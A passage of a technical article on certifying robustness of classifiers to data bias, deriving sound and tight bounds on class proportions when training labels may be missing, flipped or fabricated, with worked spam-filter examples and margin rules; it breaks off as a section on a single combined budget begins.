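# Bounding class proportions when training labels may be missing, flipped or fabricated

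## The quantity to be bounded and the three kinds of corruption

Supervised machine learning fits a prediction rule to a training set, a collection of examples that each pair some features (the text of an email, the income of a loan applicant) with a label somebody has already supplied (spam or not spam, repaid or defaulted). Records sometimes go missing, annotators pick the wrong label, and occasionally somebody plants examples to mislead the rule, which is called data poisoning. Usually nobody knows which examples are at fault, but people sometimes know, or are willing to assume, an upper limit on the number of faults. That limit alone is enough to bound how far the recorded share of each label can be from its share in the clean data, meaning the data as they should have been.

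A label's class proportion is the share of a dataset's examples that carry that label. It is written p = c/N, where c is the recorded number of examples with the label and N is the recorded size of the dataset. For example, if a file holds 100 email messages, 60 labeled spam and 40 labeled not spam, then for spam c = 60, N = 100 and p = 0.6.

Some learners predict from little more than a fraction of two counts. A decision tree sends each new case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, then predicts the most frequent label among the training examples in that leaf. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives a toy example in which a leaf holds nine training points, seven white and two black. The tree labels a new case in that leaf white, with a probability of 7/9. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a similar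 vote without a tree. It finds a fixed number of training points closest to the new case and returns the most frequent label among them (*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, 2023).

A bound on the class proportion can settle whether the faults matter to such a vote. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, give a hiring example in which five applicants scored above 3 on a test and four of the five have a positive label. Suppose that at most one Black applicant in the dataset received a wrongful rejection. The positive share among the five is then 0.8 or 1. Both are above one half, so the tree accepts a new high-scoring applicant whichever dataset is the clean one. (Faults can also change which question the learner picks for the tree. In this example they do not; the experiments with decision trees deal with the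 general case.)

Other people want the proportion itself. For example, an auditor might report that a lender refused 30% of the applications on file. A reader who suspects that some refusals are missing from the file will want to know what the figure could have been with them included.

### Missing, flipped and fabricated examples

Meyer and colleagues distinguish three ways a recorded dataset can differ from the clean one, and they give each a budget, the largest number of examples it may affect.

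Missing examples belong in the dataset but were not recorded, as when a survey skips low-income neighbourhoods. With a budget of m, the clean dataset contains every recorded example plus at most m others, which may have any features and any label.

Flipped examples have the right features but the wrong label. For example, if a bank refused a loan out of prejudice, the label is a refusal when it should be an approval. With a budget of l, the clean dataset has the same size and features as the recorded one and differs from it in at most l labels.

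Fabricated examples are ones that should not be in the dataset. They include fraudulent entries, but the paper also mentions over-collected data on men, so "fabricated" need not imply bad intent. With a budget of k, the clean dataset is what remains after removing at most k of the recorded examples. The paper's notation for the three kinds of corruption is MISS, FLIP and FAKE.

A budget is an upper limit, so m = 5 allows for anywhere from zero to five missing examples. The possible datasets are all those that could be the clean one, given the recorded dataset and the budgets, and they always include the recorded dataset itself. Someone has to choose the budgets, because the recorded data doesn't determine them. Meyer and colleagues warn that their proofs may not apply to the real data if the user has described the bias wrongly. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni,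 2023) describes a hypothetical spam filter whose owner inspects a small portion of the training mail, estimates that up to 2% of the labels are wrong, and sets the budget for flips at 0.02 times the size of the dataset.

For the 100 messages, let all three budgets be 5. (Equal budgets simplify the arithmetic but would be rare in practice.) One possible dataset arises if two legitimate messages never reached the file, three messages recorded as spam are newsletters that the recipients had signed up for, and a prankster planted another of the spam messages. Correcting these errors adds two messages to the 40 legitimate ones, moves three from the 60 spam messages to the legitimate ones, and removes one more from the spam. That leaves 56 spam messages out of 101, a class proportion of about 0.554. The possible datasets range in size from 95 to 105 messages. The margin is the count of the most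 frequent label minus the count of the runner-up, which is 20 in the recorded data.

The definitions need one change before anyone applies them to a real table. Meyer and colleagues define a dataset as a set of pairs of features and label, but a table can contain the same pair more than once, and a set cannot. Suppose that 30 of the 60 spam messages are identical, which is plausible. Treated as a set, the file shrinks to 31 spam messages and 40 others, p falls from 0.6 to 31/71, or about 0.44, and the majority label changes although nobody has corrupted anything. The set definitions also exclude some ordinary faults. A missing message could not be a second copy of one already in the file. And if the file held the same text once as spam and once as not spam, correcting either label would merge the two entries into one.

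The remedy is to treat the dataset as a multiset, in which every row counts, including duplicates. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) define the addition and removal of examples this way in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, and Drews and colleagues use a multiset of labels to state their sharpest formula for the class proportion. All counts below, including c and N, are counts of rows.

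### Backward from the recorded data, or forward from the clean data

The definitions above start from the recorded data and describe what the clean data could have been. Much work on poisoning instead starts from clean data and describes what an attacker could turn them into. Gao and colleagues consider attackers who may flip, add, remove or replace up to a given number of training examples. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) defines a function that maps a dataset to the set of all its poisoned versions, with separate cases for insertion, deletion, modification and several of their combinations. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also starts from clean training data and aims to find the largest number of label flips that leaves a given prediction unchanged.

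Drews and colleagues use the backward reading. They assume that an attacker has added some number of malicious examples to the training set, so they remove examples from the recorded set to obtain every training set the attacker could have started from. Anyone defending a learner is in the same position. In the threat model of *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, the defender sees the corrupted dataset but does not know how many examples the attacker replaced or, apart from a small verified sample, which ones.

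The relation between a clean dataset and a recorded one is the same whichever of the two we hold fixed. Flips look almost the same in both directions, because another flip undoes a flip. Deletion and addition swap roles, since each undoes the other.

| Fault in the recorded data | Forward: the attacker's step from the clean data | Backward: the analyst's step to a possible dataset | Size of the possible dataset |
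|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, budget m | delete up to m examples | add up to m examples | N to N + m |
| Flipped, budget l | change up to l labels | change up to l labels | N |
| Fabricated, budget k | add up to k examples | remove up to k examples | N − k to N |

Applying the corruption to the recorded file instead of reversing it gives wrong bounds. Suppose the only problem with the 100 messages is that somebody deleted up to five others. Reversing this means adding up to five messages of either kind, so the spam share of the clean file lies between 60/105 and 65/105, or about 0.571 and 0.619. An analyst who instead deletes up to five messages from the recorded file gets bounds of 55/95 and 60/95, or about 0.579 and 0.632. That interval excludes 0.571, which is the true share if the lost messages were five legitimate ones.

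Some measures of corruption avoid this mistake. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) count insertions and deletions together by counting the examples that occur in only one of the two training sets, clean or poisoned. The total is the same whichever set we start from. A flip counts as two, one deletion and one insertion. However, separate budgets can represent the suspicion that messages are missing but none are fabricated, which a single total cannot.

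It is worth having a separate budget l for flips, even though Levine and Feizi's accounting might suggest that they don't need one. A legitimate message labeled as spam changes the counts exactly as one missing legitimate message and one fabricated spam message would together. But a separate l fits the common case where, as Meyer and colleagues put it, one trusts the features of all the data but doubts some of the labels. Also, checking for annotators' mistakes gives evidence about l but not about m or k.

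The bounds below all run backward, since a person with a suspect file has the recorded data and lacks the clean ones.

### Too many datasets to list

The range of p runs from the smallest to the largest proportion across all possible datasets, but there are soon too many datasets to check each one. For 13 points, of which up to two may be fabricated, Drews and colleagues count 92 possible datasets: 78 with two points removed, 13 with one removed, and the original. For 1,000 points, of which up to ten may be fabricated, they count about 10^23. Meyer and colleagues consider flipped labels in a dataset with 1,000 women, ten of whom may have wrongly received a negative label, and count more than 10^23 possible datasets. A computer checking a million of these per second would need over three billion years. If examples may be missing and a feature can take any real value, even one missing row gives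 infinitely many possible datasets.

Yet these datasets have very few distinct values of p. If the 100 messages are all different and the five flips are the only corruption allowed, there are 79,375,496 possible datasets. Each contains from 55 to 65 spam messages, so p can take only eleven values.

Working with counts makes proofs feasible. Drews and colleagues observe that the steps of tree learning depend on aggregate counts and don't need the individual examples. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) applies the same idea to nearest-neighbour votes. It uses label counts instead of examining each of a very large number of neighbour sets, and it only needs to test the most damaging case, in which the analyst removes as many neighbours with the winning label as the budget allows. Similarly, to bound a class proportion p, one finds the permitted changes to the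 counts that push p lowest and highest, then proves that no other permitted change pushes it further.

### Sound bounds and tight bounds

An interval is a sound bound if it contains the class proportion of every possible dataset. A sound bound is tight if each of its ends is the class proportion of some possible dataset; Meyer and colleagues call such a bound precise. With up to five flips among the 100 messages, the interval [0.55, 0.65] is both sound and tight. The interval [0.56, 0.65] is not sound, because the spam share would be 0.55 if five of the spam labels were wrong. The interval [0.50, 0.70] is sound but not tight, because five flips cannot change the share to 0.50 or 0.70.

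An unsound interval is worse than a loose one, because it can lead to a proof of something false, while a loose one only wastes information. But loose intervals arise easily. If up to two of the nine points in the earlier leaf, with seven white and two black, may be fabricated, the white count lies between 5 and 7 and the size of the leaf between 7 and 9. Ordinary interval arithmetic divides the smallest count by the largest size, giving a lower end of 5/9, a share that no possible dataset has. Reducing the white count to 5 requires removing two points, which also reduces the size to 7, so the true minimum is 5/7. Drews and colleagues point out this loss. They present the loose formula because its correctness is easier to see, but use the exact one in their software.

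The difference doesn't matter in that leaf, since 5/9 and 5/7 both exceed one half. It can matter when the vote is closer. With six white points and three black, the loose lower end is 4/9 and the true one is 4/7, so only the true one shows that white keeps its majority.

Work on certification has a related pair of terms. According to Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, a sound algorithm declares a property true only if it is true, and a complete algorithm confirms the property whenever it is true. A certificate is a proof that a stated result holds for every possible dataset. A sound interval that lies wholly above one half therefore certifies that the label has a majority. If the interval is also tight, the test is complete for this one question, because a lower end at or below one half is then the actual share in some possible dataset, and in that dataset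 the label has no majority. (Usage varies. Sosnin and colleagues keep the word certification for methods that are sound but incomplete, while *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) applies it to a method that is both sound and complete.)

The bounds are tight only in the sense that both endpoints can be reached. Between 0.55 and 0.65, the flips can produce just nine other values, since the spam share of 100 messages must be a multiple of 0.01. A share of 0.575, for example, is impossible. If the budgets are right, the interval is certain to contain the clean proportion, unlike the confidence intervals reported with opinion polls. It does not indicate which value inside it is most likely.

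## Proofs for one kind of corruption at a time

When a file has only one kind of fault, two of the three budgets are zero, and each case has a short formula for the lowest and highest possible class proportions. A proof must show that the interval is sound, then give a possible dataset at each end to show that it is tight.

All three formulas appear in the paper by Meyer and colleagues, and Drews and colleagues had the one for fabricated examples earlier. (The printed versions contain some slips, which the checks of soundness bring out.)

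### Missing examples

If up to m examples are missing, the clean class proportion lies between c/(N + m) and (c + m)/(N + m).

To see where this comes from, imagine putting the missing rows back. Let a be the number of restored rows that carry the label in question and b the number that carry any other label. The proportion becomes

F(a, b) = (c + a)/(N + a + b),

where a and b are whole numbers whose sum is at most m. The features of the restored rows make no difference, which is why infinitely many possible datasets cause no trouble here.

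In their appendix, Meyer and colleagues treat a and b as real numbers and examine the partial derivatives of F. They state that the derivative is positive for a and negative for b over the whole range, so the proportion rises with a and falls with b. The minimum is therefore at a = 0 and b = m, and the maximum is at a = m and b = 0. The values of F at these points are the two ends of the interval. Because the result holds for all real numbers in the range, it also holds for the whole numbers.

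This is correct in outline, but it leaves two gaps.

One gap is the word "positive", since the derivative with respect to a, (N − c + b)/(N + a + b)², is zero when c = N and b = 0. If every message is spam, the spam share is 1, and restoring another spam message leaves it at 1. Likewise, restoring a legitimate message to a file with no spam leaves the share at 0. The gap is harmless because the proof only needs the weaker claim that restoring a row with the label never lowers the share and restoring any other row never raises it.

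The other gap is that the appendix ignores the budget that a and b share. It lets each run from 0 to m separately, which would allow a = b = m, or ten restored messages on a budget of five. Searching too large a region cannot make the interval unsound, since the region still includes every possible dataset, but it could make the interval loose if an extreme point exceeded the budget. Here both extreme points are within the budget, because each uses all of it on one variable. A careful proof still has to check this, and the check takes more work when several kinds of corruption occur together.

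A version with whole-number differences closes both gaps and needs no calculus. Adding one row with the label changes the share by

(c + 1)/(N + 1) − c/N = (N − c)/(N(N + 1)),

which is zero or more. Adding one row with another label changes it by −c/(N(N + 1)), which is zero or less. Both statements hold for any file with at least one row, so they can be applied repeatedly.

Suppose that in some possible dataset, a of the restored rows carry the label and b do not. Removing the a rows one at a time never raises the share, because adding a row with the label never lowers it. Adding rows with other labels until there are m restored rows doesn't raise the share either. The result has c rows with the label out of N + m, so the share in the original possible dataset was at least c/(N + m). Because the removals come before the additions, the number of restored rows never exceeds m. The same argument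 with the two kinds of row exchanged proves the upper end.

For example, suppose the clean version of the 100 messages contains one more spam message and two more legitimate ones, so its spam share is 61/103, or about 0.592. Removing the extra spam message lowers the share to 60/102, about 0.588, and then adding three more legitimate messages lowers it to 60/105, about 0.571.

That last dataset also shows that the lower end of the interval [0.571, 0.619] is tight, since a budget of five allows five legitimate messages to be missing. If the five missing messages are all spam instead, the share is 65/105, which is the upper end.

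Knowing that the number of missing rows equals the assumed maximum would not narrow the interval. Suppose the lender with a 30% refusal rate has 1,000 applications on file and up to 100 more are missing. The true refusal rate lies between 300/1,100 and 400/1,100, or about 27% and 36%. If the lender then confirms that exactly 100 are missing, the interval stays the same, because both ends are already calculated with 100 missing applications.

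*Fast and Reliable Missing Data Contingency Analysis with Predicate-Constraints* (Liang, Shang and colleagues, 2020) addresses a more general form of this problem in databases. An analyst states how many rows of each kind may be missing and what values they may hold, and the method computes the range of a count, sum or average by optimizing over whole numbers of rows. A class proportion is the average of a column that holds 1 for rows with the label and 0 for the others, so the missing-data interval is the simplest case. With a single limit on the missing rows, the formula gives the interval without optimization.

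Liang and colleagues also argue for such worst-case ranges over extrapolation, which assumes that the missing rows resemble the recorded ones. That assumption is doubtful if, say, a lender loses refusals more often than approvals. In one comparison, they gave a statistical method a random sample of the missing rows. Its nominal 95% intervals still missed the true answer 6.9% of the time, and its nominal 99.99% intervals missed it 0.8% of the time. The worst-case ranges never missed it, though this depended on the constraints being correct.

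The same formula appears in the imprecise Dirichlet model, which estimates an unknown probability by starting from every possible prior guess t between 0 and 1 and giving each guess the weight of s observations. The estimate for a given t is (c + st)/(N + s). As t runs from 0 to 1, the estimate runs from c/(N + s) to (c + s)/(N + s), which is the missing-data interval with s in place of m. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) interprets s as a number of hidden observations. But s is usually set to only 1 or 2, to allow for uncertainty about the prior and without counting lost rows, so it can't replace an estimate of m.

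### Flipped labels

If up to l labels are wrong, the clean class proportion lies between (c − l)/N and (c + l)/N.

This is the easiest case, because the size of the dataset stays at N. Let a be the number of rows that lose the label when the analyst corrects the file, and b the number that gain it. The proportion becomes (c − a + b)/N, with a + b at most l. Each lost label lowers the proportion by 1/N, and each gained label raises it by 1/N. Within the shared budget, the proportion is therefore smallest when a = l and b = 0, and largest when a = 0 and b = l.

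With three or more labels, some corrections don't affect the spam share. If the file also had a "newsletter" label, changing a message from "legitimate" to "newsletter" would use one of the l flips but leave the share the same. Such flips cannot move the share past either bound.

The interval is tight because changing the labels of l rows can reach either end. Giving a different label to any l rows that have the label reaches the lower end, and giving the label to l rows that lack it reaches the upper end. For the 100 messages, these ends are 0.55 and 0.65.

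### Fabricated examples

If up to k examples are fabricated, the clean class proportion lies between (c − k)/(N − k) and c/(N − k).

Here the analyst deletes a rows with the label and b rows without it, which gives

F(a, b) = (c − a)/(N − a − b),

with a + b at most k. Deleting one row with the label changes the share by

(c − 1)/(N − 1) − c/N = −(N − c)/(N(N − 1)),

and deleting one row without it changes the share by +c/(N(N − 1)). For the 100 messages, deleting one spam message lowers the spam share by 40/9,900, about 0.0040, while deleting one legitimate message raises it by 60/9,900, about 0.0061. As before, the effect is zero when there is nothing to dilute. If all the messages are spam, the ones that remain after a deletion are still all spam.

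The rest of the proof works like the one for missing examples. To reach the lower end from any possible dataset, we put back the b deleted rows without the label, then delete more rows with the label until k rows are deleted in total. Neither step raises the share, which ends at (c − k)/(N − k). To reach the upper end, we put back the a deleted rows with the label, then delete more rows without it until the total is again k, which gives c/(N − k) without ever lowering the share.

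If the five fabricated messages are all spam, the clean file has 55 spam messages out of 95. If they are all legitimate, it has 60 out of 95. These are the extreme cases, so the interval for the spam proportion is [0.579, 0.632].

Drews and colleagues' software computes the same two ends by sorting. It assigns 1 to each row with the label and 0 to every other row, then averages the N − k smallest entries for the lower end and the N − k largest for the upper end. In the example, the 95 smallest entries are 40 zeros and 55 ones, and the 95 largest are 60 ones and 35 zeros. Deleting fewer than k rows can't push either end further out. The lowest average with one fewer deletion comes from putting back the smallest deleted entry, which is at least as large as every entry kept, so the average cannot fall.

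A shorter proof uses only the ranges of the count and the size. After at most k deletions, the count is at most c and the size is at least N − k, so the label's share is at most c/(N − k). By the same reasoning, the combined share of all the other labels is at most (N − c)/(N − k). The label's own share is one minus theirs, so it is at least (c − k)/(N − k).

Using the other labels avoids the loss seen in the leaf with nine points. Dividing the smallest count by the largest size would give a lower end of 0.55 here instead of 0.579. *Efficient Query Repair for Aggregate Constraints* (2025), a paper on database queries, bounds averages by dividing a range for the sum by a range for the count. That rule is sound, but for a class proportion it gets only one end exactly right. With fabricated examples, the upper end is exact and the lower end is too low. With missing examples, the lower end of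 60/105 is exact, but the upper end is 65/100 when the true maximum is 65/105.

### Classes smaller than the budget

The formulas for flipped and fabricated examples assume there are enough rows to change. This assumption often fails in a decision tree, because the budget applies to the whole file, while a leaf may hold only a few of its rows and could contain all of the faults.

Take the leaf from the hiring example, with five applicants, four of them accepted, and suppose that up to two labels may be wrong. The simple formula gives an upper end of (4 + 2)/5, or 1.2, which is impossible. There is only one rejection to correct, so the true maximum is 1. In general, an analyst can take the label away from at most c rows and give it to at most N − c rows. The bounds for flips become

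[(c − min(l, c))/N, (c + min(l, N − c))/N].

The same limits apply to deletions. The bounds for fabricated examples become

[(c − min(k, c))/(N − min(k, c)), c/(N − min(k, N − c))].

If up to two of the five applicants may be fabricated, the accepted share is lowest when both are accepted applicants, which gives 2/3. It is highest when the one rejected applicant is fabricated, which gives 4/4. Deleting a second applicant can't raise the share, because it is already 1.

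Both proofs carry over, with the step-by-step argument stopping when no row of the required kind remains. Missing examples need no such limits, since any number of rows might have gone unrecorded. They can never bring the proportion of a recorded label down to zero, however large m is, whereas flips and fabrications can do so as soon as the budget equals c. For fabrications, this also requires the file to contain some other label.

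If the budget k is at least the number of rows N, the entire dataset could be fabricated and the clean one might be empty. Its class proportion would then be 0/0, which is undefined. Drews and colleagues set the interval to [0, 1] for every label when k = N. Meyer and colleagues do so when all the rows carry the same label and k is at least N.

For a leaf that contains both labels, [0, 1] is a tight bound and needs no special rule. A budget of N − 1 is already enough, since the one genuine row could have either label. For a leaf in which all rows share one label, [0, 1] is only a convention, because every possible dataset with at least one row has a proportion of 1 for that label. The convention is cautious because it prevents a tool from certifying a prediction based on a leaf that may have no genuine training data.

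### How wide the intervals are

The width of each interval is its upper end minus its lower end. The table applies when no class is smaller than the budget.

| Fault | Bounds on the class proportion | Width | Spam share, budget of 5 | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | c/(N + m) to (c + m)/(N + m) | m/(N + m) | 0.571 to 0.619 | 0.048 |
| Flipped | (c − l)/N to (c + l)/N | 2l/N | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.100 |
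| Fabricated | (c − k)/(N − k) to c/(N − k) | k/(N − k) | 0.579 to 0.632 | 0.053 |

None of the widths depends on c, so the interval for a label with 60 of the 100 rows is as wide as the interval for a label with 10.

Flips give an interval about twice as wide because each one amounts to a deletion and an addition.

The value of p does affect where the interval lies. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, rewrite the missing-data bounds for a leaf in a form that makes this visible:

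lower end = p − p × m/(N + m), upper end = p + (1 − p) × m/(N + m).

So a fraction p of the width lies below the recorded proportion and the remaining 1 − p lies above it. For the spam share of 0.6, missing messages could lower the figure by 0.029 but raise it by only 0.019. The corresponding form for fabricated examples reverses the two fractions:

lower end = p − (1 − p) × k/(N − k), upper end = p + p × k/(N − k).

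If some messages are fabricated, the spam share could be too high by up to 0.021 or too low by up to 0.032. For a conclusion that depends on a label having a majority, five missing rows are therefore a slightly greater risk than five fabricated ones, even though the interval for fabricated rows is wider. Flipped labels could make the share wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction.

The intervals also grow differently as the budgets rise. The missing-data interval is 0.5 wide when as many rows are missing as were recorded, and its width never reaches 1. The intervals for fabrications and flips can each reach a width of 1 when the budget is half the file, if exactly half of the rows have the label.

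This is because each missing row is added to a larger file than the one before, so it has less effect. In the example, the first missing legitimate message lowers the spam share by about 0.0059 and the fifth by about 0.0055. The effect grows with each fabricated row, because each deletion leaves a smaller file.

Zhu and colleagues keep a tree's structure fixed, suppose that a given number of unlabeled examples are added to its leaves, and ask how much this could change the scores that measure each feature's contribution to a prediction. Nobody knows which leaves the new examples would reach, and checking every way of distributing them would take too long. But each further example in a leaf has less effect than the last, so a greedy rule finds the worst case by assigning the examples one at a time, always to the leaf where the next one changes the score most. The rule isn't guaranteed to find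 the worst case for fabricated examples, which are deleted rather than added, because a leaf where the first deletion has little effect may be the one where several deletions together have the most.

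## Proofs when the three kinds occur together

When a file may have all three kinds of fault, adding up their separate effects gives wrong bounds. For the 100 messages, with each budget at 5, the separate effects add up to a drop of 0.09962 in the spam share, from 0.6 to 0.50038, which would leave spam in the majority. But if five legitimate messages are missing, five spam labels are wrong and five other spam messages are fabricated, the clean file has 50 spam messages out of 100, which is not a majority. The combined case therefore needs its own proof, which first requires choosing the order in which the analyst makes the corrections.

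### Why order can matter

Meyer and colleagues apply the corrections by first adding missing rows, then flipping labels, then removing fabricated rows. The order can matter when each fault can affect only certain rows.

For example, suppose somebody marked one issue of a newsletter as spam by mistake, and a clean-up script then deleted it because of that mark. The 100 messages that remain include no issues of the newsletter. The analyst suspects something of this sort and allows for one missing row and one wrong label. The missing row must be an issue of the newsletter marked as spam, and the wrong label must also be on an issue of the newsletter. If the analyst adds the missing row first and then changes its label to legitimate, the result is the true share of 60/101, or about 0.594. If the analyst flips first, there is no issue in the file to flip, and adding one afterwards gives 61/101,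 or about 0.604. The resulting range of 0.6 to 0.604 excludes the true share. The analyst therefore has to undo the errors in reverse order, starting with the deletion because it happened last.

Meyer and colleagues prove that adding, then flipping, then removing can generate every dataset that any other order can. They take an arbitrary dataset produced by one of the other five orders and group its rows by what happened to them. Some rows are untouched, and others were only added, only flipped or only removed, which any order can do. The remaining rows went through two operations. A row must exist before it can be flipped or removed, and a removed row can't be flipped, so only three such histories are possible: added then flipped, added then removed, and flipped then removed.

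| Order of corrections | Add, then flip the same row | Add, then remove it | Flip, then remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| add, flip, remove | yes | yes | yes |
| add, remove, flip | yes | yes | no |
| flip, add, remove | no | yes | yes |
| flip, remove, add | no | no | yes |
| remove, add, flip | yes | no | no |
| remove, flip, add | no | no | no |

The first order allows all three histories, so it can reproduce any row that another order produces. Each row uses the same operations as before, which keeps the totals within the budgets. (For the order remove, add, flip, the printed proof gives the wrong reason, that flipping comes before removing. The reason it needs is that adding comes before flipping.)

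Someone might also state two budgets of the same kind, such as one for each of two annotators' wrong labels. Meyer and colleagues show that their order doesn't matter unless a flip's condition involves the label, in which case the first flip can make a row ineligible for the second.

If any row can have any fault, all six orders of applying the three kinds give the same possible datasets. Adding a spam message and then flipping its label gives the same file as adding a legitimate one. Adding a row and then removing it changes nothing, and flipping a row before removing it is the same as removing it. Any two faults on the same row can therefore be replaced by one fault or none.

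Research on elections deals with a similar problem, in which voters correspond to rows and candidates to labels. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, consider an attacker who can add, delete and bribe voters, with a separate limit on each. Their definition puts bribery last, so the attacker can also bribe voters who have just been added. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) forbids deleting newly added voters as unrealistic. This rule makes no difference when the limits are maximums, since the attacker can add fewer voters instead, but it may matter when the attacker must reach each limit exactly. For example, deleting exactly three rows from a two-row file requires adding a row and then deleting it, which the rule forbids.

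### The combined interval

If up to m examples are missing, up to l labels are wrong and up to k examples are fabricated, the clean class proportion lies between

(c − l − k)/(N − k + m) and (c + l + m)/(N − k + m),

cut off at 0 and 1.

To prove this, let s be the number of rows with the label in some possible dataset, and o the number with any other label. Only flips and deletions can reduce s, so it is at least c − l − k. Only flips and additions can increase o, which starts at N − c, so o is at most N − c + l + m. The share s/(s + o) never rises when s falls or when o rises. It is therefore at least

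(c − l − k)/[(c − l − k) + (N − c + l + m)],

and the denominator simplifies to N − k + m. For the upper end, s is at most c + l + m and o is at least N − c − l − k, and these have the same sum.

Meyer and colleagues derive these endpoints with partial derivatives, as they do for missing examples alone, but now with six variables, two for each kind of corruption. They again overlook that the two variables in each pair share a budget, and again this does not invalidate the result.

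The interval is tight because one dataset reaches each end. To reach the lower end, the analyst adds m rows without the label, takes the label away from l rows that have it, and deletes k other rows that have it. For the 100 messages, these steps change the spam share as follows:

60/100 → 60/105 → 55/105 → 50/100.

To reach the upper end, the analyst adds m rows with the label, gives the label to l rows that lack it, and deletes k other rows that lack it:

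60/100 → 65/105 → 70/105 → 70/100.

The combined interval is thus [0.50, 0.70]. Its width is (2l + m + k)/(N − k + m), or 20/100 here.

These constructions need enough rows to change. If l + k is at least c, the analyst can eliminate the label entirely and the lower end is 0. If l + k is at least N − c, the analyst can eliminate every other label and the upper end is 1. (The only exception is when this would leave the file empty.)

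Testing these two conditions directly is safer than calculating the fractions and then cutting off out-of-range values. Suppose two of the five rows in a leaf carry the label, one row may be missing, and eight rows somewhere in the file may be fabricated. The formula for the lower end gives (2 − 8)/(5 − 8 + 1), which is −6/−2, or 3. Replacing negative results with 0 wouldn't catch this error. Meyer and colleagues avoid the problem by first capping the deletion budget at the number of rows available.

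They also say that their composite bound is not precise, but their counterexample restricts which labels may be wrong. Without that restriction, the two datasets above show that the bound is tight.

### When the most frequent label stays ahead

The most frequent label is certain to stay strictly ahead exactly when

margin > 2l + m + k.

A missing row can reduce the lead over a rival by at most one, if it has the rival's label, and so can a fabricated row, if it has the leader's label. A flipped row can reduce the lead by two, because the leader loses a row and the rival gains it. If the leader's margin over the runner-up exceeds the sum of the largest possible reductions from all such rows, no rival can catch up, since every other label starts at least as far behind as the runner-up.

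If the margin is at most the sum, the leader is not ahead in at least one possible dataset. To construct one, the analyst adds m rows with the runner-up's label, flips l rows from the leader to the runner-up, and deletes k of the leader's other rows. This reduces the lead by exactly 2l + m + k, to zero or less. If the leader has too few rows for all these changes, the analyst can reduce its count to zero, which also leaves it with no lead.

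In the running example, the margin is 20 and the sum is 10 + 5 + 5, which is also 20. A tie is possible, so the label is not certified. If the budget for flips is 4, the sum is 18. The worst case is then 51 spam messages and 49 legitimate ones, so spam is certain to keep its lead.

If ties went to the leader, a margin equal to the sum would be enough. Levine and Feizi's certificate accounts for how ties are broken. They train many classifiers on separate parts of the data and let them vote, with ties going to the label with the smaller index. Adding or deleting one training example can change one classifier's vote, which has the same effect on the vote count as a flipped label. They therefore compute the certificate by subtracting one from the vote margin if a tie would go to the rival, then halving the result and rounding down.

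Election auditors also count this kind of error twice. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for verifiable voting at remote locations, uses the term "two-vote overstatement" for an electronic record that shows a vote for the winner when the paper ballot is for the loser. With missing ballots, auditors can sometimes do better than subtract their number from the margin. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) shows that an audit based on a random sample needs an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, and worst-case assumptions only about the sampled ballots that auditors can't find. This limits the risk of confirming a wrong winner, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof covering every possible dataset. It also depends on having trustworthy paper ballots to compare with the records, and the owner of a training set may have no equivalent.

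Meyer and colleagues certify a prediction if the lower end of one label's interval is above the upper end of every other label's interval. Comparing intervals loses no information here, because the dataset in the proof puts the leader at its lower end and the runner-up at its upper end simultaneously. It could lose information if the two ends were reached only in different datasets. Both ends have the denominator N − k + m, so comparing them is the same as applying the margin rule, which compares c₁ − l − k with c₂ + l + m, where c₁ and c₂ are the recorded counts of the two labels.

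With two labels this is obvious, since the shares add up to 1, but it also holds with three or more. Suppose a file has 45 spam messages, 30 legitimate ones and 25 newsletters, and that each budget is 3. The spam share lies between 0.39 and 0.51, and the legitimate share between 0.24 and 0.36. Spam is certain to keep the largest share, although it has no majority in the recorded file and may not have one in the clean file.

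Checking whether a particular label could take the lead is harder, because it may have to pass several rivals. Suppose there are 35 spam messages, 35 legitimate ones and 30 newsletters, and up to three labels are wrong. Newsletters could pass either of the other labels, but not both. Faliszewski and colleagues solve the corresponding voting problem with a greedy method. It adds as many supporters of the chosen candidate as the limit allows, then repeatedly deletes a supporter of the currently strongest rival, and finally bribes voters in the same way.

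### A missing row and a fabricated row make a flip

If the budgets for missing and fabricated examples are both r and no labels are wrong, the combined formula gives

[(c − r)/N, (c + r)/N],

which is the interval for r flips. So five missing and five fabricated messages give the same range for the spam share as five wrong labels, namely [0.55, 0.65]. With five flips as well, the range is the same as for ten flips. If m and k differ, the smaller of them can be added to l, leaving only the excess of the larger. For example, eight missing, two flipped and three fabricated rows give the same interval as five flipped and five missing ones.

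The possible datasets differ, however. Deleting a row and adding it back with another label reproduces any flip, so r missing and r fabricated examples allow everything that r flips do. They also allow the new row to have different features and the file to change size. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* uses an intermediate model, in which the attacker replaces up to a given number of examples with arbitrary ones. This keeps the size fixed and includes label flips as a special case. Replacing r rows also gives the same interval for the class proportion.

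The extra freedom can matter to a learner that uses the features. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, Meyer and colleagues certify 71.5% of test cases when up to 0.1% of the labels may be wrong. With budgets of 0.1% for missing examples and 0.1% for fabricated ones, they certify 52.9% according to their results table, or 50.5% according to their text, a figure that seems to come from a neighbouring row of the table. The class-proportion intervals in each leaf are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the choice of question for the tree. Additions and deletions, unlike flips, make the number of rows on each side of a question uncertain. More questions could then be the best one, and the prediction has to hold for all of them.

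### One budget for all three kinds

Sometimes we can bound the total number of faults but not the number of each kind. Suppose that at most B rows in total are missing, flipped or fabricated.

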